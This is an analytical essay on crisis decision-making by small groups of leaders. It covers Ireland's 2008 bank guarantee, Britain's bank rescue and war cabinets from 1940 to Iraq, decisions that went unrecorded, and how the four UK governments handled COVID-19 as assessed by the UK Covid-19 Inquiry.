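By 2013 the banking collapse had cost Irish taxpayers about €64 billion, according to The Journal (2013), but the guarantee agreed in one night did not cause all of that loss. In evidence that the Bank for International Settlements (2015) republished, Honohan said people had focused too much on the guarantee, because the banks had already made most of the loans that caused the losses. The guarantee added to the cost mainly by stopping the state from making some of the banks' lenders share those losses. Nobody can calculate exactly how much it added without knowing whether a narrower guarantee would have prevented a run.

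### A first step in London

The British government already had a year's experience of bank rescues. City AM's *Timeline* lists a law of February 2008 that let the Treasury nationalise the mortgage lender Northern Rock, an April scheme for swapping banks' mortgage assets for government debt, and the nationalisation of another lender, Bradford & Bingley, on 29 September. In October the prime minister, Gordon Brown, and Darling decided to offer capital to the whole system rather than keep rescuing banks individually or copy Ireland's guarantee. They had worked on the plan with officials and bankers before the final night.

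On Tuesday 7 October, RBS warned Darling that it was about to run out of cash. According to The Independent, Darling and about 30 officials stopped for a takeaway curry at 9:30 that evening while negotiators from eight banks and building societies waited in a nearby room. The government announced its package before the markets opened on Wednesday. *UK announces £500 billion bail-out plan* reports that £25 billion of capital was for the eight institutions and another £25 billion was for others that qualified. The government also offered at least £200 billion in short-term loans and guaranteed about £250 billion of new bank borrowing.

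This announcement left open which banks would take the capital, how much they would get and what the taxpayer would receive in return. The bankers came back on Friday and negotiated through the weekend. LittleSis' *2008 Bank Bailout* reproduces an account in which Darling remembered the deadline as seven o'clock on Monday morning. On 13 October the government said it would put £37 billion into RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. CMS's *Banking reform at the edge of the precipice* notes that it bought mostly ordinary shares, which gave taxpayers more control, although early reports had led investors to expect preference shares. The five extra days let ministers settle the expensive details after they had calmed the immediate panic, while secret loans from the Bank of England kept RBS and HBOS open.

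### How far the comparison goes

Preparation was most useful when it covered everything needed to carry out an option. London had a law, money, willing banks and a way to keep them open while negotiations continued. New York had a timetable and $20 billion, but its plan depended on a buyer whose regulator might refuse. Dublin had a nationalisation bill almost ready but did not use it until January 2009. On the evening of the decision, the only announcement already drafted was for a guarantee. Having the draft may have made a guarantee easier to choose, though the central bank had probably written it because the governor already favoured one.

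The case for outside experts is more modest. McDonagh might have persuaded ministers to question the regulator's assurances, but he had no better figures and could not have valued Anglo's loans by morning. Bankers know more about each other's businesses but also have money at stake. Wall Street's chiefs worried about helping a competitor, and according to Cardiff, the Irish bankers asked for a guarantee that covered their own banks. A government needs people who can check such claims, and it must hire them and give them access to the banks' books before the night of the decision.

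The strongest lesson is to choose a first step that leaves later choices open, but a promise that a government can easily withdraw cannot be completely convincing. A short-term guarantee of deposits would have left Ireland freer to impose losses on bondholders later, but it might not have reassured the lenders whose money the banks needed that week.

The results do not show which group decided best. The American government eventually profited on AIG and the British government lost about £10 billion on RBS, but both results depended heavily on later events. Ireland's banks were also far larger relative to its economy than Britain's, and the sum it guaranteed was more than twice its annual output. Timing alone gave Britain another advantage, because by 7 October its ministers had seen what followed Lehman's bankruptcy and watched depositors move money to Ireland as soon as Dublin announced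 its guarantee.

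## War cabinets, sofa government and missing records

Like the ministers in Dublin on the night of the bank guarantee, British cabinets worked without official minutes until the First World War. They also had no agenda or secretary. Lord Curzon told the House of Lords in 1918 that ministers often had only a hazy idea of what they had decided. In December 1916 the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, began directing the war with four colleagues, including Curzon, and appointed Maurice Hankey as secretary to record their decisions.

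### How a cabinet hands over a war

A small committee of British ministers gets its authority from the whole cabinet. Alex Thomas, a former civil servant, writes in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (2023) that most decisions formally belong to the cabinet or to the ministers who run departments, and that the prime minister has few legal powers of his or her own.

A prime minister who wants five people to run a war creates a committee to act for the rest of the cabinet, choosing its members and remit with advice from the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service. Cabinet Office officials serve as its secretariat. They ask departments for papers, bring the conflicting advice together and circulate it before the meeting, so that a home secretary, for example, has time to consider objections to a naval plan. Afterwards they write minutes recording what ministers decided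 and what each department must do. Ministers who missed the meeting can read them too. Minutes of full cabinet meetings circulate in numbered copies, which makes a leak easier to trace. The copy reproduced in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1982) is number 79.

Such a committee differs from COBR, the crisis meeting named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR brings ministers, officials and outside agencies together to share information and coordinate their work. Thomas describes it as a place more for preparing and recording decisions than for making them.

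Britain has used both standing and improvised committees to run wars. Seymour-Ure (1984), in *British 'War Cabinets' in Limited Wars*, compared Korea, Suez and the Falklands. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Clement Attlee already had a Defence Committee with its own executive powers, and the cabinet mainly managed Parliament and public opinion. Prime ministers set up smaller groups specifically for Suez in 1956 and the Falklands in 1982. The full cabinet could still take the major decisions in all three wars, but Seymour-Ure thought this power amounted to a veto that ministers were unlikely to use.

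He also warned that members of the small group may develop tunnel vision and give too much weight to military or technical advice. The full cabinet is better placed to notice that a sensible military step would wreck some other policy, but only if it hears about the step in time.

### Whether to ask for terms: May 1940

Winston Churchill had been prime minister for just over two weeks when his war cabinet discussed whether to seek peace. German forces had trapped most of the British army in France around Dunkirk. Italy was still neutral, and the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted Britain to join him in approaching Benito Mussolini, who might mediate with Hitler. The Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940* follows the argument through the minutes of 26 to 28 May, when the war cabinet met nine times.

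| Member | Office | Party | View of an approach to Mussolini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston Churchill | Prime minister | Conservative | Against, though on 26 May he said he did not object to some approach |
| Lord Halifax | Foreign secretary | Conservative | Worth trying, provided Britain kept its independence |
| Neville Chamberlain | Lord president of the council | Conservative leader | Against a flat refusal, but by 28 May he thought an approach would achieve nothing for now |
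| Clement Attlee | Lord privy seal | Labour leader | Against, because it would lead to asking for peace terms |
| Arthur Greenwood | Minister without portfolio | Labour deputy leader | Against, because news of it would damage Britain |

Churchill also invited Archibald Sinclair, the air secretary and Liberal leader, who was an old friend and opposed the approach.

Halifax had met the Italian ambassador on 25 May and told him that Britain might discuss peace if its liberty and independence were safe. He and Churchill had more in common than popular accounts suggest. Both wanted an independent Britain, and both doubted that Hitler would offer tolerable terms. The National Archives' *Light in the darkest hour* says it is inaccurate to call Halifax's position defeatist.

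Halifax and Churchill disagreed mainly about whether the peace terms would get worse with time. Halifax thought Britain might get better terms before France left the war and German aircraft bombed Britain's aircraft factories. Churchill replied that Hitler would insist on stopping British rearmament now, so the terms would be no worse even if Britain fought on and lost. He argued that if Britain was still unbeaten in two or three months, its position would be much stronger. He also thought that opening talks would put the government on a "slippery slope", because a country known to be asking for terms would find it hard to go on fighting.

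The ministers had military advice, but it could not settle the matter. Their advisers wrote, in a paper quoted in Diplomat Magazine's *Cabinet's Finest Hour*, that Germany had most of the advantages and that the real test was whether British morale could make up for them. The advisers believed it could. Nobody yet knew how many soldiers would escape from Dunkirk.

On 27 May Halifax complained that Churchill had changed his position overnight. The day before, he said, Churchill would have been thankful to get out on terms that preserved Britain's essential strength, even if it had to give up some territory. Now he seemed to want to fight to the finish whatever the offer. Halifax told the Foreign Office's senior official that he could no longer work with Churchill, and he appears to have threatened to resign, which could have brought down the new government. Churchill took him for a walk in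 the garden, but no one recorded what they said.

The war cabinet's three Conservatives were divided. Chamberlain, whose opinion mattered most to the party's MPs, agreed with Halifax that Britain should consider terms that left it independent. Without the two Labour members, Attlee and Greenwood, Churchill might have been outnumbered on that principle. They gave him a majority, and they led a party whose refusal to serve under Chamberlain had helped make Churchill prime minister.

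At four o'clock on 28 May the war cabinet met at the House of Commons. Chamberlain still thought acceptable terms would be worth considering, but concluded that Mussolini was unlikely to offer any at that moment, and the others broadly agreed. At five Churchill met about 25 ministers from outside the war cabinet. He told them how bad things were in France and said that if Britain's long history had to end, it should end only "when each one of us lies choking in his own blood". By his account, several ran to his chair and patted him on the back. At seven he reported their enthusiasm to the war cabinet, which agreed on a reply turning Reynaud down.

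The meeting with the wider ministry strengthened Churchill, because anyone who resigned after it would know that most of the government was against him. Some historians present it as the manoeuvre that defeated Halifax, but Chamberlain had already decided against an immediate approach before it began. It was also a poor form of consultation, since the ministers heard the case for talks only from Churchill, who opposed them. Its main value was political, because the people who would have to defend the decision learned of it the same day and could object to the prime minister in person.

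Churchill later wrote that the question of whether to fight on alone never appeared on the war cabinet's agenda. The minutes show that ministers did discuss it, contradicting his account much as Kennedy's tapes contradict his brother's memoir. The secretaries put the most sensitive exchanges in a separate "confidential annex", which very few people saw, so ministers could speak frankly and historians could still learn decades later what they had said. The record is good, but part of one meeting on 26 May was not minuted.

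### The Falklands committee

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on Friday 2 April 1982. The full cabinet decided that evening to send a naval task force, and on the following Tuesday Margaret Thatcher set up a committee to direct the campaign. It was formally a sub-committee of the cabinet's Overseas and Defence Policy Committee, with the initials OD(SA), for South Atlantic. Thatcher (2015), in *Memoir of the Falklands War*, which she wrote in 1983, lists the other ministers as:

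- William Whitelaw, the home secretary
- Francis Pym, the foreign secretary
- John Nott, the defence secretary
- Cecil Parkinson, who was chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and also chaired the Conservative Party

Admiral Terence Lewin, the chief of the defence staff, and Antony Acland, the Foreign Office's senior official, attended regularly. So did Acland's predecessor, Michael Palliser, whom Thatcher asked to work full time on the islands' longer-term problems. The attorney general, Michael Havers, joined after a few meetings because the committee constantly had to decide what counted as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. The cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, ran the secretariat.

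Thatcher deliberately left the chancellor of the exchequer, Geoffrey Howe, out of her Falklands war cabinet. Harold Macmillan, a former prime minister, had told her that mixing the economics of a war with its conduct would be fatal. Leaving Howe out kept arguments about money from slowing military decisions, but it also removed the minister most likely to ask whether the campaign was worth its cost, though he could still ask that in full cabinet.

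The committee usually began with the previous day's military events, made urgent decisions, and then turned to diplomacy. Its first paper, by Armstrong, set out its membership and terms of reference. Another was a nine-page note on rules of engagement by Armstrong, Wade-Gery and Facer of the secretariat. These rules tell commanders when their forces may attack, and Thatcher recalls that most of the ministers had never approved any before.

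The members disagreed at their first meeting, on 7 April. Nott wanted to announce a 200-mile exclusion zone around the islands, but Pym objected that this would upset the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who was arriving the next day to mediate. The committee met again at seven that evening, and the others eventually overcame Pym's objections in time for Nott to announce the zone at the end of a Commons debate. Thatcher adds that this pattern was repeated many times. When a particularly difficult decision was due on 18 May, her principal private secretary, Whitmore, told her in a note titled *Falklands* that Lewin had asked to bring the heads of all three services, and she agreed.

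The full cabinet heard regular reports. The diary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Tuesday 25 May 1982* (1982) lists a committee meeting at ten and a cabinet meeting at eleven. Only four of the 22 colleagues listed for the cabinet meeting were also listed for the committee. This arrangement kept the others informed but gave them little time to challenge what the five had just settled.

The committee's written mandate was also narrower than its work. Its terms of reference were to keep events "under review" and to report as necessary to its parent committee, with no mention of ordering attacks.

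### An order before lunch

On 30 April the committee authorised an attack on Argentina's aircraft carrier outside the exclusion zone, within certain geographical limits. Havers and Pym had legal doubts. According to the *New Statesman*'s *Belgrano Papers*, published in 1984, they warned Thatcher in a minute dated 1 May that such an attack was likely to be illegal. Thatcher thought Britain had already given enough warning on 23 April, when it told Argentina that it would respond to any warship that threatened British forces, wherever that ship was.

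On Sunday 2 May ministers and commanders met at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. The fleet's commander, Admiral John Fieldhouse, reported that a submarine, HMS *Conqueror*, was following the cruiser *General Belgrano* just outside the zone. Two destroyers armed with anti-ship missiles accompanied the cruiser. The carrier was somewhere to the north, and British submarines had lost track of it. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 29 November 1982 vol 33 c103W* (1982), the record of a minister's answer to Parliament, the task force commander feared a pincer movement and worried that *Conqueror* would lose the cruiser in shallow water.

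Thatcher quickly called together Whitelaw, Nott, Parkinson, Havers, Lewin, Fieldhouse and Acland. *Falklands*, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for the note of their conversation, gives the time as 12:45. They agreed that British forces could attack any Argentine warship on the same terms as the carrier. The order left fleet headquarters at about 1:30, before the committee formally met at 2:30. That evening *Conqueror* torpedoed the *Belgrano*, killing 323 people.

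Four of the committee's five ministers took part in this decision, with their military and legal advisers, so it was much more than a private conversation. The fifth, Pym, who had doubted the earlier change, was in Washington, where he and Haig were discussing a Peruvian peace plan. Acland represented the Foreign Office. Thatcher later said that nobody at Chequers knew of the plan, and she denied that the government sank the cruiser to wreck it. If she was right, the group lacked a relevant fact because the member who knew it was abroad, although the plan closely resembled one that Argentina had just rejected.

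The military case for acting quickly was strong. Ministers had heard that the cruiser might escape and that British ships were in danger, and an hour's delay could have had serious consequences. *Conqueror* had a damaged radio mast and did not report receiving the order until after five o'clock. Waiting for the formal meeting would probably have made little difference, but nobody at Chequers could have known that.

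The decision was unusually well documented for one made so fast. An official wrote a two-page note of the conversation, and Wright, in *Falklands*, recorded Acland's telephone call explaining the decision to the Foreign Office. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cabinet* points out that the formal minutes of the later meeting put the earlier decision about the carrier on 29 April, a day too early. Thatcher's memoir wrongly puts the sinking on 3 May. Historians could correct both errors because they had several independent documents.

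Parliament had to wait much longer. On 4 May Nott told MPs that the submarine had detected the cruiser at eight on the evening of the attack, and that the cruiser had been closing on the task force. In fact *Conqueror* had been following the cruiser for more than a day, and it had turned west, away from the British ships. The Guardian reported that the contradiction between Nott's account and that of the submarine's captain first led the Labour MP Tam Dalyell to pursue the matter. In 1984, when a select committee asked about the rules of engagement, officials drafted advice on how ministers should respond. A civil servant, Clive Ponting, leaked the advice to Dalyell, and a jury acquitted Ponting of breaking the Official Secrets Act. Good minutes do little for accountability while only the decision-makers can read them. The government had good reason to keep its rules secret during the fighting,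 but a much weaker one two years later.

### On the sofa before Iraq

Tony Blair also relied on a handful of people as he moved towards war with Iraq, but they worked differently from the group in 1982. Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, described how in his July 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. From April 2002 until the invasion in March 2003, about 25 meetings of the ministers, officials and military officers most closely involved provided the framework for decisions. The cabinet's Defence and Overseas Policy Committee did not meet about Iraq. Journalists called this style "sofa government", after the furniture in Blair's office.

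Iraq was on the full cabinet's agenda 24 times in the year before the war, but ministers heard about it mostly through spoken briefings from Blair, the foreign secretary and the defence secretary. Officials had written papers that Butler considered excellent, but nobody circulated them to the cabinet. A minister for education or transport who listens to a ten-minute summary can ask about what the speaker mentions but is unlikely to discover what the speaker has left out.

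Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in July 2016, had access to far more of the documents. It found that officials had minuted only some of the important meetings. On 28 July 2002 Blair sent President George W. Bush a personal note that began with a promise to be with him "whatever". Blair's closest aides saw a draft, but the foreign and defence secretaries had no chance to comment before he sent it. Chilcot thought they should have had that chance, because the note set out the British government's position at length.

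The legal decision followed a similar course. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave Blair a long written opinion that set out arguments on both sides. He then concluded more firmly that the war would be lawful if Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations. Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that he believed it had, and Blair's office did so. Chilcot could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on. When the cabinet met on 17 March, ministers received a short statement of Goldsmith's conclusion but not the longer opinion, and they did not discuss the legal arguments in detail. Chilcot called the way the government reached its legal position "far from satisfactory", but did not rule on whether the war was legal.

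Blair's defenders make a reasonable case for informality. His chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, has argued that prime ministers have always settled important matters in small groups, and that a cabinet of more than twenty is too large for real debate. Ministers and officials may also speak more honestly if they don't expect to be quoted in a newspaper. Butler himself did not claim there was one ideal system of cabinet government.

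However, speed is a weak excuse here because the government had about a year. The Falklands committee met formally 23 times in under four weeks and still had papers and a secretariat. The need for candour is a better argument, but the confidential annexes of 1940 show that a government can keep a record and limit who reads it. Blair also didn't have to withhold the papers from everyone else to keep his group small.

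It is much harder to show that formal meetings would have prevented the war. The intelligence was wrong before it reached ministers, and a cabinet that read every paper might still have trusted it. Even without a formal committee, Robin Cook, the leader of the House of Commons, doubted the case for war and resigned over it. But circulating the papers would have given other ministers a better chance to spot weaknesses, such as how little planning there was for Iraq after the invasion. After Butler's report, Blair accepted that a small group handling military planning and diplomacy in any future crisis should operate as a formal cabinet committee.

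### Decisions nobody wrote down

A missing record can do harm during the emergency itself. In January 2012 the Japanese public learned that the headquarters set up for the Fukushima accident had kept no minutes. A government review found that ten of fifteen bodies dealing with the disaster had failed to keep proper ones. Officials reconstructed the headquarters' discussions from people's notes and published the reconstruction that March. It showed that at the first meeting, on the evening of the earthquake, an unidentified speaker warned that the reactors could melt down once the emergency batteries ran out after about eight hours. Minutes circulated that night would have passed the warning to officials who were not in the room.

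The American strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen on 15 March 2025 show that even the people carrying out a spoken decision can be unsure what was decided. The national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had set up a group for senior officials on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, who later published the messages. The day before the strikes, Vice President JD Vance wrote that he thought they were a mistake and suggested waiting a month. The argument ended soon after a White House aide, Stephen Miller, wrote that "as I heard it", the president had given a green light. No one in the published messages mentioned a written decision that could have confirmed what President Donald Trump had ordered, or on what conditions.

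Some of the messages were set to delete themselves. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent details of the strikes from his personal phone a few hours before they took place. This broke the department's rules and could have endangered the mission and its pilots. The investigators could not recover all the messages from the department and relied partly on the transcript in *The Atlantic*. The public has a fairly full account of the discussion only because the national security adviser invited a journalist by mistake.

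Britain's COVID-19 inquiry had to work with incomplete records. About 5,000 WhatsApp messages from the first months of 2020 were missing from Boris Johnson's old phone, and he said he did not know why. Rishi Sunak, who had been chancellor, said he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages. In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon told the inquiry that she had deleted hers, but that anything important was in the official record. Her claim is harder to verify because some of her government's key meetings, known as Gold Command, had no minutes.

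These people decided which messages were worth keeping, even though an inquiry might later examine their own conduct. Much of what they deleted was probably trivial, such as jokes and arrangements for phone calls. British guidance issued in 2023 lets ministers use private messaging apps, and even disappearing messages, as long as they copy significant government business to an official system. The Scottish government announced in December 2024 that it would stop using WhatsApp for its business. A ban is easier to enforce than a test of significance, though people in a hurry may still use the app they know best. In a crisis, it would help to make one official responsible for recording each decision, with the time and the main reasons, whichever channel the leaders used to reach it.

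Matina Stevi, a journalist at *The New York Times*, asked the European Commission for text messages that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged with the head of Pfizer while the EU was buying COVID-19 vaccines. The Commission replied that it did not have them. In May 2025, the General Court of the European Union annulled this refusal, ruling that a public body must explain credibly where it looked for missing documents and why it cannot find them. The court also found that the Commission had failed to give a plausible reason for treating the messages as too unimportant to keep.

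The ruling did not lead to the release of the texts. The Commission later explained that von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at them in 2021 and decided they only helped to arrange calls, so nobody had registered them. She had since changed phones, and no one outside her office can now check whether he was right.

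## How four UK governments decided on COVID-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reconstructed most of what British leaders did in 2020 and 2021, despite missing messages. Its chair, Baroness Heather Hallett, published her report on political decision-making in November 2025. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments, which control health policy, while the UK government decides for England. Four governments therefore faced the same virus at the same time with much of the same scientific advice, but they made decisions in very different ways.

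### From COBR to the Quad

In January and February 2020 the UK government handled the virus through COBR, its emergency committee, chaired by the health secretary, Matt Hancock. Under the usual rule, one lead department manages an emergency. The Inquiry called this approach fatally flawed for a pandemic, which affects nearly every department, and concluded that Boris Johnson should have taken the chair by 18 February. He did so in early March and made the main decisions himself from then on.

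COBR is designed for short emergencies such as terrorist attacks, and by mid-March officials doubted that it could manage the whole response. On 16 March the government added four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for healthcare, public services, the economy and international matters. Their chairs brought problems to Johnson at a daily 9:15 meeting.

The groups lasted less than three months. Their remits overlapped, so ministers duplicated each other's work. The groups were also poor at finding fault, because each chair ran the department the group was supposed to check. In March the head of Johnson's policy unit, Munira Mirza, warned that the health department was overwhelmed. But Hancock chaired the healthcare group, which left little opportunity to question his department's supply of ventilators and protective equipment. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, later agreed that there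 was a danger in letting a department "mark its own homework".

Meanwhile, Hancock was assuring Johnson's office that his department was coping. The Inquiry found these assurances unjustified. Hancock denied misleading anyone and said nobody had raised the problem with him, although his most senior official remembered doing so once. Appointing a chair from another department would have been an easy remedy.

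When Johnson fell seriously ill in April, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, deputised for him with no written guidance. Raab began meeting Gove, Hancock and Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, in a group known as the Quad. Johnson kept using it after he recovered. The Quad worked out how to ease the first lockdown, and larger bodies then approved its decisions.

Two senior officials, Helen MacNamara and Martin Reynolds, reviewed these arrangements in May. On their advice, Johnson replaced the four groups with two cabinet committees. He chaired Covid-S, which set strategy and included six other ministers. Gove usually chaired Covid-O, which dealt with operations. A new taskforce of officials in the Cabinet Office prepared the advice for both.

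Before the taskforce existed, the health department pressed for restrictions and the Treasury pressed to keep the economy open. Having two strong departments argue in front of the leader resembled George's multiple advocacy, except that nobody acted as custodian. Alex Thomas told the Inquiry that decisions became a "tug-of-war". Johnson often faced a choice between protecting health and protecting the economy, even though an early lockdown that quickly reduced infections might have protected both.

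The taskforce improved matters, but according to MacNamara, its officials in effect argued for a particular course and asked the committees to approve it, a weakness George would have recognised. Ministers then did not hear the objections that other departments would normally have raised.

### The Cabinet hears last

COBR decided to impose the first lockdown on 23 March, and the Cabinet discussed it only after the public knew. In May most ministers had one day to approve the Quad's plan for leaving lockdown before the government announced it. In the autumn Covid-O decided on England's second lockdown. The Cabinet learned of this a few hours before the announcement on 31 October, after the media had begun discussing it.

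Johnson told the Inquiry that the Cabinet had taken many key decisions, and Sunak called its meetings "the forum in which key decisions were made". They may be right in a formal sense, since the Cabinet did approve some of the plans, but the order of events is strong evidence against them. Gove accepted that ministers had sometimes become involved too late. Lord Sedwill, then cabinet secretary, said he had to remind Johnson to involve the Cabinet in forming a decision as well as approving it.

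The need for speed is a reasonable excuse for what happened in March but a poor one for the autumn, when Johnson announced the second lockdown about six weeks after advisers first called for new restrictions. A small group cannot decide quickly if its leader keeps reopening the question. On the morning of 18 September, Sedwill's successor, Simon Case, told Hancock that Johnson was warming to a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but by the end of the day Johnson preferred tougher local measures. Dominic Cummings, his chief adviser, said that in March Johnson had changed his mind depending on whom he had spoken to last.

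Hallett suggests that Johnson might have acted earlier if he had used the Cabinet properly. He might have found it harder to reverse a decision made in front of all his colleagues. But a full debate could also have strengthened the ministers who opposed restrictions, so this remains a guess.

### Loud voices and missing people

The Inquiry described the culture at the centre of the UK government as toxic and chaotic. In the May 2020 review, staff spoke of a "superhero bunfight" and of people talking over junior women or ignoring them. MacNamara recalled that the few women at meetings sat in the back row or attended by video with their screens off. Some witnesses had quarrelled badly with each other, which is a reason to treat their accounts with caution, but the review was written at the time and cannot be a product of hindsight.

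The senior ministers and advisers were mostly white men. The Inquiry linked this to particular gaps, such as how little they considered lockdown's effect on domestic abuse. Their data had similar gaps. On 26 March, those at the daily meeting decided to discuss only figures on the government's new Covid-19 dashboard. This made it harder to pick numbers to suit a policy, but ministers sometimes overlooked harms that the dashboard did not measure, including the effects of missed schooling.

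Johnson accepted that too many meetings had been "too male dominated" but denied ignoring the effects of decisions on women. He also denied that the culture had affected decisions, and said he preferred a "disputatious" office to one that quietly agreed with him or the scientists. That preference is sensible, and it makes groupthink unlikely for most of 2020. But argument helps a leader only if people with different knowledge can take part, and the Inquiry found that louder voices prevailed. According to Cummings, Johnson once defended the chaos because it meant everyone had to look to him to see who was in charge.

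### Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast

Nicola Sturgeon's government in Edinburgh also relied on a small circle, though a much calmer one. From 24 August 2020 she held meetings, known as Gold Command, with senior decision-makers and advisers, usually the day before the Scottish Cabinet met. Sturgeon justified the lack of minutes by saying these were not decision-making meetings in the way Cabinet meetings were. Humza Yousaf, one of her ministers, accepted that some decisions had not reached the rest of the Cabinet.

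Sturgeon had worked this way before Gold Command existed. On 17 March 2020 the Scottish Cabinet agreed to keep considering whether to close schools. Sturgeon and her deputy, John Swinney, then made the decision themselves, and the next day she said schools would probably close that Friday. She read widely and asked advisers to tell her where they disagreed, so she was probably better informed than her narrow circle suggests, but her colleagues had less chance to question her. "She actually wants none of us," her national clinical director, Jason Leitch, wrote in a message to Yousaf.

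In Wales, Mark Drakeford enlarged his Cabinet's meetings in March 2020 to include every minister and deputy minister. They usually decided by consensus, and the Inquiry found only two occasions when Drakeford had to make the final decision himself. Opposition leaders and a representative of the 22 local councils could join a separate group for sharing information. A few urgent decisions, including closing schools, bypassed the Cabinet, but the Inquiry considered the Cabinet fully engaged throughout.

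Northern Ireland's Executive is a compulsory coalition, and in 2020 it included five parties. Each minister runs a department independently, and the first minister and deputy first minister cannot give the others orders. Collective responsibility, which binds ministers elsewhere in the UK, does not apply. The Executive resumed in January 2020 after a three-year suspension, and it left the early response to COVID-19 largely to the health department.

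On 9 November 2020 the Northern Ireland Executive began a four-day meeting on whether to extend its restrictions by two weeks. Ministers from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) called for a cross-community vote, a safeguard from the 1998 peace agreement. In such a vote, a proposal needs either a majority overall and among both unionists and nationalists, or 60% overall and 40% of each group. This allowed the DUP's four ministers to block the two-week extension and then a one-week version. Leaks let outsiders follow the dispute as it happened.

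Hallett thought this use of the vote was inappropriate, because restrictions protected some people in every community and took away the livelihoods of others. She also noted that power-sharing could have given decisions more democratic legitimacy than those made elsewhere in the UK, because ministers could have presented them as the choice of all the parties.

### The most inclusive process and the highest mortality

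From August to December 2020, Wales had the highest mortality of the four nations, adjusted for age differences between their populations. Scotland, where a narrow circle made the decisions, acted faster that autumn and had a milder second wave. The table shows how far each nation's mortality was above average in those months (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), alongside the main autumn restrictions described in the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

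| Nation | Who settled most decisions | Main restrictions in autumn 2020 | Mortality above average, August to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Johnson with a few ministers and advisers | National lockdown from 5 November | 5.8% |
| Scotland | Sturgeon with a few ministers and advisers | Strict local measures, introduced quickly | 3.5% |
| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Two-week "firebreak" lockdown from 23 October, 18 days after advice that further restrictions were needed | 10.5% |
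| Northern Ireland | A divided Executive, with much left to departments | Four-week circuit breaker from 16 October, although the advice was for six weeks | 10.1% |

The Welsh result is good evidence that an inclusive process does not guarantee timely action. The Inquiry, as reported in BBC News' *Early Covid response in Wales 'inadequate', report finds*, says the high mortality was probably due to failed local restrictions, a late firebreak and ministers' decision to relax measures faster than scientists advised. The firebreak seems to have worked. According to the Welsh Government's *Impact of COVID-19 protections in Wales* (2023), infections fell in the two weeks after it began, while they were still rising in north-east and south-west England. This is the government's own analysis, but it fits the Inquiry's view that ministers acted too late and relaxed measures too quickly.

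These cases do not show that a small circle decides better. Johnson's circle was about as narrow as Sturgeon's, but it was slower than the Welsh Cabinet. Sturgeon's government acted too late in March and again in December, when the more infectious Alpha variant spread, so its way of working alone cannot explain why it acted quickly in the autumn. Wales and Northern Ireland had almost the same excess mortality, although the Welsh government worked by consensus and Northern Ireland's was bitterly divided.

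The ranking also changed from one wave to the next. Between March and June 2020, mortality was 27.3% above average in England, 21.3% in Scotland, 14.3% in Wales and 11.1% in Northern Ireland. Four nations are too few to test the effect of decision-making structures, especially since they also differed in health, housing and how early the virus arrived.

Some bereaved families in Wales found Hallett's praise for the Welsh Government hard to accept. In remarks published by Nation.Cymru, Anna-Louise Marsh-Rees of Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice Cymru asked how Hallett could commend the way the government functioned without explaining the death rate. The Inquiry offered a brief explanation, but the objection has some force because ministers can listen to everyone present and still misjudge when to act.

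### The cost of a week

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier, on or just after 16 March 2020, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London modelled the earlier lockdown and estimated that it would have reduced deaths by 48%. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 figure by subtracting the team's estimate of deaths from the actual number.

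A week can matter this much because infections were growing exponentially. In the simplest case, the size of a wave is proportional to the number of people infected when restrictions take hold. Acting a week earlier then halves the wave if infections double every seven days, and cuts it by three-quarters if they double every three and a half. The estimated effect of acting earlier therefore depends heavily on the growth rate in the model, and also on whether people would have obeyed the rules as readily a week earlier, when fewer had died.

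In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the phrase "modelling has established" in the Inquiry's executive summary made the result sound too certain. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that his calculation brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week. The figure of 23,000 deaths is therefore an estimate for delaying both sets of measures, and moving the lockdown alone would presumably have saved fewer lives. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusion that the lockdown came too late.

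The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said that the main report used more careful language and that its finding on timing rested on all the evidence, of which the model was only an illustration. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports a stronger criticism from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact.

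Connah's defence is reasonable for the general claim that delay caused many deaths, but the number should be given much less weight than it got in the headlines. It also does not measure the harm done by sidelining the Cabinet. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that the Inquiry also faulted leading scientists for advising against an early lockdown, and a fully engaged Cabinet would have heard the same advice.

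### Reforms on paper

Four of the Inquiry's nineteen recommendations deal most directly with the inner circle and the checks on it:

- Recommendation 10 asks governments to plan how they will move from COBR to longer-term strategy and operations groups, with express provision for involving the Cabinet and a minister to represent vulnerable people.
- Recommendation 11 calls for formal arrangements to replace a prime minister or first minister who cannot work.
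- Recommendation 12 calls for a central taskforce in each nation, with its procedures designed in advance.
- Recommendation 15 would normally require a legislature to approve sweeping emergency regulations before they take effect. When ministers have to act first, the regulations should typically expire within two months. Ministers should also report to the legislature every two months on how they have used their powers.

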